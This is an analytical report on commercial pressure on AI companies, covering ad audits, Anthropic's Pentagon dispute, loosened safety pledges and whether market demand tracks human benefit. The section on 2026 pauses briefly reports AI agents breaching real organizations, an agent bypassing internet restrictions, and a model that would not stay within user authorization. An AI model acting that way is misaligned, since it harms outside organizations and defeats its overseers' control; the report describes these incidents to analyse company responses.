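Labelled ads are the easiest to check. Researchers can open accounts, ask the same questions every week and record every ad to see whether any appear after a question about antidepressants or in an account whose owner says they are 15. It is harder to find out why a particular user got a particular ad, since that depends on years of that person's chats.

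Finding paid influence inside answers takes a fair comparison and a large sample. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a mattress brand in 20 percent of answers about mattresses, and an auditor suspects that the brand's advertising has raised that share. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 25 percent, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about 1,100 answers from each of the two groups being compared. Detecting a rise to 22 percent takes about 6,500 from each. If the auditor tested all 100,000 advertisers this way, about 5,000 would look favoured by chance.

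OpenAI's gradual expansion of ads created an opportunity to test whether they affected ChatGPT's answers. Ads began in the United States in February and in Britain in August, so between those dates an auditor could have asked ChatGPT the same questions from both countries. A brand that became more common only in American answers after it began to advertise would have been suspicious. With ads now in 89 countries, fewer places are left to compare. The Plus, Pro and business plans still carry no ads, but their subscribers often get a different model from people on the free plan and Go, so differences in answers could come from the model instead of the ads.

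This test would miss a change made in training, because the same altered model could answer everyone, in every country and on every plan. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users without access to the training data cannot check whether OpenAI has tilted answers towards a product. Researchers could still ask each new model the same questions and count how often it recommends buying something. A rise would be a warning sign, though it could also mean that the model had learned about more products or users were asking it for more shopping help.

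OpenAI has promised to optimize answers "for user benefit and not revenue". Checking this would take internal records of which reward signals went into training, and of whether the managers who chose between two versions could see how much advertising revenue each would bring in. A regulator or a court could demand those records. Altman's December 2025 call for better use of user signals shows why they matter, because a click on an ad is also a user signal.

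Anthropic's refusal of ads rules out the first two routes for Claude but not the third. Outsiders could measure whether newer versions of Claude write longer answers, but that would not show whether anyone at Anthropic had wanted the extra revenue.

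## When companies gave up revenue and when they loosened their commitments

Anthropic gave up little revenue by refusing advertisements, so that decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if keeping a principle cost it a lot of money. In 2025 and 2026 several AI companies faced costlier choices, and some weakened or dropped earlier promises.

A decision counts here as mission over profit if it meets three conditions:

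1. The cost was material, and the company knew about it when it decided.
2. Law, liability, security or reputation does not explain the choice by itself.
3. The company kept to its decision when rivals did otherwise.

These conditions test motive, and a decision that fails them may still be good for the public. A company that withdraws a dangerous product because it fears a lawsuit protects its users just as much as one that acts from conscience. But the company that feared a lawsuit will probably keep selling the next dangerous product if nobody can sue over it. The evidence also tends to make companies look better than they are, because they announce their sacrifices but not most of their compromises.

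### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. That autumn the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those two.

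On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused on 26 February, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He argued that AI can assemble scattered, legally purchased records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that current law has not caught up with this. On weapons, he argued that today's models are not reliable enough. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military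 contractors from doing any business with the company.

The contract was worth $100 million a year, about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. The threatened ban put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made that estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to estimate high, but even $2 billion would have been about 6 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Hegseth had described the ban two days before Amodei refused, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking.

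The Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, so the law does not explain the refusal. Fear of blame might explain part of it. A company whose model picked the wrong target would face public outrage, and Amodei's reliability argument is consistent with that fear. Fear of blame explains the surveillance limit less well, because Amodei conceded that some of this surveillance may be legal and objected to it anyway.

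The most plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic refused for the sake of its reputation. Claude passed ChatGPT as the top U.S. app after the Pentagon dispute (Axios, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people a day signed up in the following week. But most of the new users paid nothing, and Anthropic would need more than eight million new subscribers at $20 a month to replace $2 billion a year. More than a hundred business customers, who matter more to its revenue, contacted the company in alarm. Anthropic had also defended the two limits in private emails since December 2025, long before it could have expected the president to bring it so much publicity. The refusal may have helped it hire and keep engineers, a benefit that is harder to value.

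Within hours, that same Friday, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits that Axios described as similar to Anthropic's. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Anthropic kept its two limits, although talks went on for several more days and a Pentagon official wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". The compromise they were close to is not public.

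The limits had barely restricted the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei knew of no real use that had run into them, and that the company was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons. He was refusing to give up a right he had never needed to use, which narrows what Anthropic was defending but does not reduce what the ban costs the company. The refusal passes the test more clearly than any other case here, though it is unclear how much it will finally cost.

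### Two courts, one record

The cost depends partly on the courts. Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. She concluded that officials had punished the company for criticizing them in public, which violates the First Amendment. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

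On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. This law covers risks from "any person", so the two judges in the majority thought it did not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had given both incidents little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

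The two rulings imply different risks for a company that refuses the government. On Lin's reading, the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's advocacy played no part and that the order followed from its refusal of a contract term. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company has no access to a model after delivery. If that reasoning survives, the Pentagon has a lawful reason to exclude a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests.

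Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude still face legal risk. Investors seem to have considered the loss bearable, since they still bid up Anthropic's shares when it listed in November.

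Amodei also wrote in his statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, that was more than the Pentagon contract was worth. But some of those firms were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and Anthropic was lobbying Washington for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so security and politics could explain the decision without any appeal to humanity's benefit.

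### Pauses, a shelved model and a delay

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their own agents had attacked real organizations. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after Claude models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

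In late September OpenAI went further and paused training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces this to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within what users had authorized.

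These decisions, especially shelving the model, probably cost a lot, but neither company published an estimate. The other explanations for them are strong. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and possibly criminal charges, and by September OpenAI already faced a Senate inquiry. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product that business customers would not want. OpenAI's safety committee can also halt a release, so management may not have had a free choice.

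The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is still the strongest of these cases, because OpenAI accepted a foreseeable competitive loss. Anthropic and Google both announced new flagship models within a week of the report. The case would pass the test if internal records showed that managers expected to face no consequences for releasing the model and still declined to do so.

The evidence is weaker in Meta's case. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay of a Muse model to suggest that the industry did not need to slow down together. He gave no figure for the cost of the delay, which came soon after Meta's August settlement over children's safety.

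### Promises that companies loosened

On the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it uses to limit catastrophic risks from its models. The court record does not connect the two events. The first version, from 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

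Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its main argument was that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, and that if it stopped alone, it would fall behind while others carried on.

Anthropic offered other commitments in return. Anthropic (2026) said the new policy would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, includes regular risk reports, external review and a roadmap of safety work. It also separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

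Publishing a risk report costs much less than pausing. An unconditional pledge to pause was also useful even if Anthropic never paused, because it gave staff a deadline. If they did not finish the safeguards in time, the company would have to pause or publicly break its word. With a condition about competitors, it can miss the deadline and still keep its word.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the company somewhat, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether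 it had met most of them.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It has since removed that pledge outright. Later in 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the withdrawal is not clear evidence that it gave up revenue for its principles.

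Google deleted the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, explained that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Their reason is serious, and Amodei also wants democracies to win. But the deletion also reopened a large market to Google. The pledge would have conflicted with the Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule in 2026 if Google had kept it, as Anthropic's limits did.

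The cost column below shows, for the three loosened promises, what keeping the promise would have cost.

| Case | Cost | Rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps two limits on military use (2026) | Up to $200 million contract, and billions threatened | Reputation with consumers and staff; fear of blame for weapon errors | Passes, though the final cost is uncertain |
| Anthropic cuts off Chinese-linked firms | Several hundred million dollars, by its own account | National security; standing in Washington | Unproven |
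| Anthropic pauses risky training and tests (2026) | Unpublished | Breaches of three organizations | Unproven |
| OpenAI pauses training (2026) | Unpublished | Attack on Hugging Face; investigations | Unproven |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Unpublished, probably large | Liability; a defective product | Unproven, but it held back while rivals released models |
| Meta delays a Muse model (2026) | Unpublished | Security; recent settlement; argument against a slowdown | Unproven |
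| Anthropic drops its unconditional pause pledge (2026) | Possible loss of its place among the leaders | A lone pause may not reduce total risk | Fails |
| OpenAI may adjust safeguards to rivals' (2025) | Possible loss of customers to a less careful rival | The same, with conditions attached | Fails if used |
| Google removes its weapons pledge (2025) | Military contracts | Democracies should lead in AI | Fails |

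Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes both fail the test because each company reserved the right to relax its commitments if its rivals did, and only restraint that holds in that situation passes. The policies therefore no longer give outsiders a reason to expect restraint when it becomes expensive, but this does not prove that either company made its change for the money.

### Whether restraint only moves the customers

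All three companies justified their changes partly by citing competition. The argument is that if one company holds back a product, its customers will buy a similar one elsewhere, so the harm happens anyway and the more careful company loses money and influence.

Economists call the share of lost customers who move to a particular rival the diversion ratio. Let H be the harm a company's product would do, d the share of its use that moves to rivals, and k the harm of the rivals' product for the same use, relative to its own. Then:

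harm avoided by holding back = H × (1 − d × k)

Suppose a company holds back a product and 70 percent of its use moves to rivals. If the rivals' product is equally harmful, holding back still avoids 30 percent of the harm. If the rivals' product is 20 percent more harmful, holding back avoids 16 percent. If all the use moves to that more harmful product, holding back increases the harm by 20 percent. The competition argument is therefore sound when customers can easily switch to something at least as dangerous, and weak in other cases.

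In the Pentagon's case, d was close to 1. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI signed the same week. The direct effect of Anthropic's refusal therefore depended on k, so it matters whether OpenAI's limits were as strict as Axios reported or as empty as Amodei claimed.

Customers sometimes move towards the more careful company. ChatGPT's one-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose by 775 percent on the Saturday after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Fortune (2026) described users posting guides for moving from ChatGPT to Claude. This is good evidence that restraint can attract customers when it is well known and easy to understand. Few people would switch chatbots because a training run they had never heard of lacked a safeguard.

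A company's restraint can also change what its rivals do. OpenAI had more reason to ask the Pentagon for limits while Anthropic's refusal was in the news. If OpenAI got real limits, the refusal plausibly influenced its contract, but the public record does not show how the terms came about.

The competition argument also justifies too much, because every developer can make it about every other. If they all accept it, they all go ahead with something each would rather nobody did. When one company drops a promise to pause, the argument becomes stronger for its rivals, because each now has one more competitor that won't stop.

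Some people reject the calculation altogether, like a doctor who refuses to help with torture even if a colleague will do it. Amodei appealed to conscience in this way two days after Anthropic adopted the competition argument in its safety policy. Anthropic can defend both positions. It is responsible for what its own model does to the people under surveillance, whereas the risk of a catastrophe depends on the whole industry, and pausing alone might leave that risk unchanged. The consequences for Anthropic also differ, since refusing the Pentagon put some of its revenue at risk, while a long pause could end its place among the leading developers.

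Anthropic argues that any slowdown must cover the whole industry. In September 2026 Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Zuckerberg disagreed, and Trump said he would never "stifle" AI. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors.

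Coordinating the pace of development is the hardest step for companies to take without government involvement. Rivals who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, which disfavors agreements to limit output even when the motive is good. They would also have to monitor one another, because a company that secretly kept training would gain the most from the agreement. If a rule requires a pause only from a company with a significant lead, two equally advanced developers would both continue, even if each would stop if the other did.

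Evaluators inside the companies could help with the checking. They could also learn what managers thought a pause would cost when they decided on it, information outsiders have lacked in nearly every case in the table.

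## Whether market demand can stand in for benefit to humanity

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it put its own judgment ahead of what a customer wanted to buy. Some defenders of markets would call that a mistake, because they think people's purchases are better evidence of what benefits them than any mission statement. If they are right, most of the commercial pressure on AI companies is harmless, because a company that pursues revenue is already serving humanity.

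### The case for demand

The main argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody holds all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is sailing half empty this week, and it never reaches a central planner in usable form. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing which happened.

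The same argument applies to chatbots. A manager at OpenAI cannot know that a bookkeeper in Leeds needs tables that paste cleanly into her accounting software, but the bookkeeper will keep paying for an assistant that produces them and cancel one that doesn't. Millions of such decisions steer a company towards meeting needs that its managers have never heard of. Hayek claimed only that people "move in the right direction", not that the result is perfect.

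Companies that follow market demand also don't have to define the good themselves. *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) argues that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. Trellis, a publication on sustainable business, quotes Friedman's complaint that executives who spend company money on social causes are in effect levying taxes and deciding how to spend them, like civil servants. This complaint is stronger for AI than for most industries, because if market demand didn't decide what benefits people, seven co-founders at Anthropic or eleven directors of OpenAI's Foundation would decide it for eight billion people who never chose them. In a market, one person can choose a blunt chatbot and another can choose a gentle one.

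Economists have tried to measure how much people gain from a product by its consumer surplus, the difference between what it is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million adult users. The main chatbot companies earned an estimated $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, so users seem to keep most of the benefit. Nguyen (2026), in *What is generative AI worth?*, put the surplus at $183 billion by July 2026, although the value to each user had fallen slightly since March.

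Three quarters of those users had no paid subscription. Developers also tend to bring abilities once limited to their best models to cheaper and free ones, so many people get for nothing what others paid for a year earlier. But the Los Angeles Times reports that some businesses are cutting back as fees rise.

The surplus estimate is uncertain because nobody in the survey actually gave up a chatbot, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. The typical user also gains far less than the average. Half of users would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11 or less. Another 12 percent refused even $500, and counting each of them at only $500 accounts for $60 of the $124.50 average, so about half of the measured benefit goes to one user in eight. Even so, a free product worth $11 a month to its typical user does some good.

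Market demand can stand in for benefit to humanity only if buyers can tell what they are getting, their purchases have no large effects on other people, they have real alternatives, and differences in income don't decide whose wants count. According to the standard theorem in favour of markets, when buyers are well informed, firms compete and there are no outside effects, nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. This can be true even in an economy where one person owns nearly everything, because the theorem doesn't address how income is distributed.

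### What buyers can judge

Hayek's argument is about people's knowledge of their own circumstances. He accepted that on scientific questions "a body of suitably chosen experts" may know best. The bookkeeper in Leeds is the best judge of whether the chatbot's tables paste cleanly, but she is a poor judge of whether it was right about her blood pressure medication, and she may never find out.

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with a car repair that may have been unnecessary. A chatbot subscription covers both credence goods and services that are easy to check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 84 percent of users sought information from chatbots and 55 percent wanted practical guidance, while 40 percent used them for technical help such as coding. People who ask for information usually don't know the answer. A user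 who renews because the coding help is excellent also rewards the company for its medical advice, whether or not that advice is good.

Most users pay nothing. Hayek noted that prices convey information less well as they become more rigid, and a price fixed at zero cannot move at all. A company with millions of free users has to learn what they want from clicks and return visits, and relying on those signals has favoured flattery and compulsive use.

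Companies that buy AI are better placed to check what they get. Yet the Los Angeles Times quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as saying that AI has delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". That claim is sweeping and may be premature, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that productivity gains often arrive years after firms adopt a new technology. If Slok is even partly right, many firms have been paying for gains they expected but have not received. Their cutbacks would then show the market working as Hayek described, but with a delay.

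### Whose wants count

Demand depends on what people can pay as well as on how much they need something. A common assumption in economics is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so that a 10 percent raise does as much for a poor person as for a rich one. Suppose a chatbot would improve someone's life by an amount g on this scale, and their income is y. The most they would pay for it, w, is the sum that leaves them exactly as well off as before:

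ln(y − w) + g = ln(y), which gives w = y × (1 − e^−g)

Willingness to pay is therefore proportional to income. With g at 0.01, a person on $60,000 a year would pay up to $597 for an improvement in their life. A person on $1,500 would pay up to $15 for the same improvement, so the richer person's gain is worth 40 times as much in dollars.

Suppose a company can build only one of two tools, each of which would give every user the same gain. The first would help 1,000 people with incomes of $60,000 and could bring in $597,000. The second would help 30,000 people with incomes of $1,500 and could bring in about $448,000. A company guided by revenue would build the first tool and help one thirtieth as many people.

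The factor of 40 comes from using a logarithm, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to income. If that value falls with the square of income, the factor is 1,600, and if it falls with the square root, the factor is about six, so demand favours the richer person in all three cases.

This can be put in terms of social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under certain assumptions about rationality, any rule for ranking outcomes that respects unanimous preferences must add up people's wellbeing with a fixed weight for each person:

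U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi argued that everyone's wellbeing should have equal weight, because someone who did not know which person they would be would give each the same importance. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a company that follows revenue in effect weights each person in proportion to their income, which nobody in the debate about humanity's benefit openly defends.

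Anthropic's revenue gives a rough picture of whose demand counts most in practice. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $8.3 billion of the $33.24 billion total in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or $1.7 billion each on average. Anthropic told investors that it expects a limited number of customers to keep providing a significant portion of its revenue, according to Financial Express. Sacra estimates that 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 each brought in 74 percent of revenue over twelve months, and some 40 million smaller customers brought in the other 26 percent. On those figures, the average large customer spent about $2.2 million and the average small one about $230, so losing one average large customer would reduce revenue as much as losing about 9,500 small ones.

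Measuring demand in dollars overstates the imbalance, because a large customer may be a company whose product serves millions of people, though those people have no direct say. If the five largest customers wanted longer coding sessions and the 40 million wanted more careful answers about health, Anthropic's sales figures would show more demand for coding.

Revenue is also concentrated by country. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people but provided nearly two thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Sales are a fair measure of whose complaints cost the company money, but a poor measure of use, since a free user in Nairobi adds nothing to them and Anthropic sells to businesses more than its main rival does.

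Language adds to the effect. Suppose it costs $20 million a year to make a model work very well in a given language. If 90 million people speak it and 5 percent of them would pay $20 a month, the company can earn over $1 billion a year. If 30 million people speak it and 2 percent would pay $2 a month, the company can earn about $14 million a year, which is less than the work costs. Models pick up some of almost every written language during pretraining, so the second group still gets a chatbot, but a worse one, and more of its users may be relying on free advice because they cannot afford a professional.

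Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, however, that Americans with higher incomes valued chatbots only slightly more than those with lower incomes. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a poorer person who asks for the same compensation as a richer one to give up a chatbot must be gaining more wellbeing from it. Within the United States, then, free chatbots may do the most good for people with the least money. A plausible reason is that rich customers cover the enormous cost of developing a model, and everyone else can then use it at a low extra cost. Income still affects which products companies develop, but it has much less effect on who can use a general assistant once it exists.

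### People outside the sale

A purchase can help or harm people who are neither buyer nor seller. If a researcher uses Claude to find a treatment, patients who have never heard of Claude benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept about 3 percent of the total benefit of major technological advances in the late twentieth century. Revenue may therefore understate the good that AI does. It also leaves out the harm AI does to outsiders, so a company cannot tell from its sales whether the uncounted benefits exceed the uncounted harms.

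Suppose an AI system costing $10,000 a year replaces an employee earning $50,000, who then finds another job at $38,000. The employer saves $40,000 a year and the worker loses $12,000. If an owner with an income of $1 million keeps the saving, the worker's loss of wellbeing is about seven times the owner's gain on the logarithmic scale. If competition forces the employer to pass the saving on to 1,000 customers with incomes of $50,000, their combined gain is about three times the worker's loss. Demand for the AI system is the same in both cases.

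Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed AI users, and about one in five thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would automate their job. They use AI anyway, and one person's refusal to use it would not save the job.

In cases of misuse, the buyer is the person doing the harm. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails may be satisfied with the product and keep paying for it. Anthropic attributes 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue to customers who broke its terms, which suggests that this demand is substantial, though not every breach hurts other people.

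Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose existential risks to society if companies do not develop it responsibly. A company can lose at most what it is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers because nobody knows the real probabilities, that a release would add $5 billion in profit and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a company worth $1.75 trillion has an expected loss of only $175 million from its own ruin, so the release looks very profitable to the company. Customers have no reason to object either, because one person's decision not to subscribe leaves the risk almost unchanged.

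**Future people.** People who are not yet born cannot buy anything. Even if a company had to pay for harming them, standard financial discounting would shrink the amount. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a loss of $1 trillion a century from now counts as $7.6 billion today, and at 1 percent, about $370 billion. Some discounting is reasonable if future people will be richer. But everyone who chooses the rate is alive now, and investors who demand high returns have no reason to choose one that is fair to people not yet born.

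Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, criticizes Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* for covering job displacement, rogue agents and catastrophe only as possible costs to the company. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once in passing and omits deskilling, in which people lose abilities they have handed over to a machine. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement", which would include who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

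A prospectus is written to inform investors, so leaving out everyone else does not show indifference to them. Chakravorti's examples also come from across the industry, including a Polish doctor whose skills declined and a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and Anthropic could fairly say that it did not cause most of them. But his main point holds, because Anthropic had a legal duty to spend those 69,800 words on investors, and no law requires a comparable document for the public. Delaware's benefit statement goes only to shareholders, and the board chooses what to measure in it.

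### Competition and products people wish did not exist

Chatbot companies compete hard for customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued these tools, which suggests that the typical user could switch without losing much. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to data from Ramp, a corporate card company. It quotes a customer's finance chief, Michael Levine of Fireblocks, as saying that "someone can jump over everybody else by coming up with the next great thing".

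There is less competition among suppliers. Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, and Reuters calculates that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Both are also its investors, suppliers and rivals. Financial Express reports that Anthropic told investors it competes for computing power with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources than us". A new developer with a safer product would have to buy computing power from firms that would rather sell their own models. Customers can choose among a handful of very large developers, and switching does not help if all of them make the same compromise.

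Competition can also fail when every customer is free to leave. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with real incentives on American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. A summary for policymakers, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), gives the results for four weeks of TikTok.

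| What the students valued | Average value |
|---|---|
| Their own access, with the usual number of users on campus | $55 |
| Their own access, with fewer users on campus | $39 |
| TikTok for the whole campus, according to its users | −$24 |
| TikTok for the whole campus, including non-users' valuations | −$43 |

The students would have paid to have TikTok switched off for everyone, themselves included. Asked why they used something they wished did not exist, they most often cited the fear of missing out. A platform can increase this kind of demand by making life worse for people who don't use it. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models a trap that users can fall into after joining, in which they post popular opinions they don't hold, their real opinions disappear from the platform, and they end up seeing more content they disagree with.

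The study covers college students and products that depend on other people using them. A chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends have never tried it, so the effect should be weaker for chatbots. But the $172 billion estimate for chatbots comes from asking people only about their own access, and TikTok also looked valuable when people were asked only about their own access.

Some uses of AI are probably traps. Suppose 100 people apply for the same job and each pays $20 for a chatbot to polish their letter. Each is right that an unpolished letter would now put them at a disadvantage. But the employer still hires one person, and the applicants have spent $2,000 without improving their chances as a group. Translating a letter from the tax office or fixing a bug doesn't have this problem, because one person's gain takes nothing from anyone else. Researchers could find out which kind of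 use is more common by asking students or job applicants what they would pay to have chatbots switched off for their whole class or profession.

### Correcting demand or replacing it

Friedman thought governments should deal with most of these problems. He wanted companies to make money "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", and his doctrine depends on those rules being good. A government can tax a harmful activity by the amount of harm it does, so that the buyer's price includes that harm. It can also make companies liable for damage or ban some products. Bursztyn and colleagues think their findings strengthen the case for taxing or restricting social media, especially the design features that penalize people who don't use it.

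These tools keep what is good about markets, since nobody has to decide how the bookkeeper in Leeds should use her chatbot. They work best where someone can measure the harm. To tax flattery, a regulator would have to know how much damage a flattering answer does, and regulators lack local knowledge just as Hayek's planners did. Liability can recover no more than a company has, which would be only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe. A legal duty to buy insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, because an insurer that doubted a company's precautions would charge it more. For the largest risks, only rules that apply before a release can work, and AI companies lobby over those rules.

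Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept Friedman's view that companies should serve their shareholders but argue that shareholders want more than money. People who buy electric cars or fair trade coffee presumably want the companies they hold shares in to behave decently too. Friedman thought companies should make money and let shareholders do good with it. Hart and Zingales agree in the case of charity, where a shareholder can give as effectively as a company. But often nobody can undo the harm a company does. They give the example of a shop that sells the high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings, which may do more good by not selling them than by donating the profits to gun control campaigns.

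In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage d to other people. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ between 0 (indifferent) and 1 (as important as their own money). A shareholder votes for the clean action if:

λ > (profit from dirty − profit from clean) / d

Suppose a flattering chatbot would earn $10 billion and do $5 billion of damage, while a candid one would earn $8 billion. If λ is the weight a shareholder gives to a dollar of damage relative to a dollar of profit, shareholders with λ above 0.4 would vote for the candid version. A profit-maximizing board would release the flattering one even if every shareholder's λ were 0.9. Hart and Zingales (2022) add in *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders increasingly press companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes at the expense of market value, so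 some shareholders evidently care about more than money.

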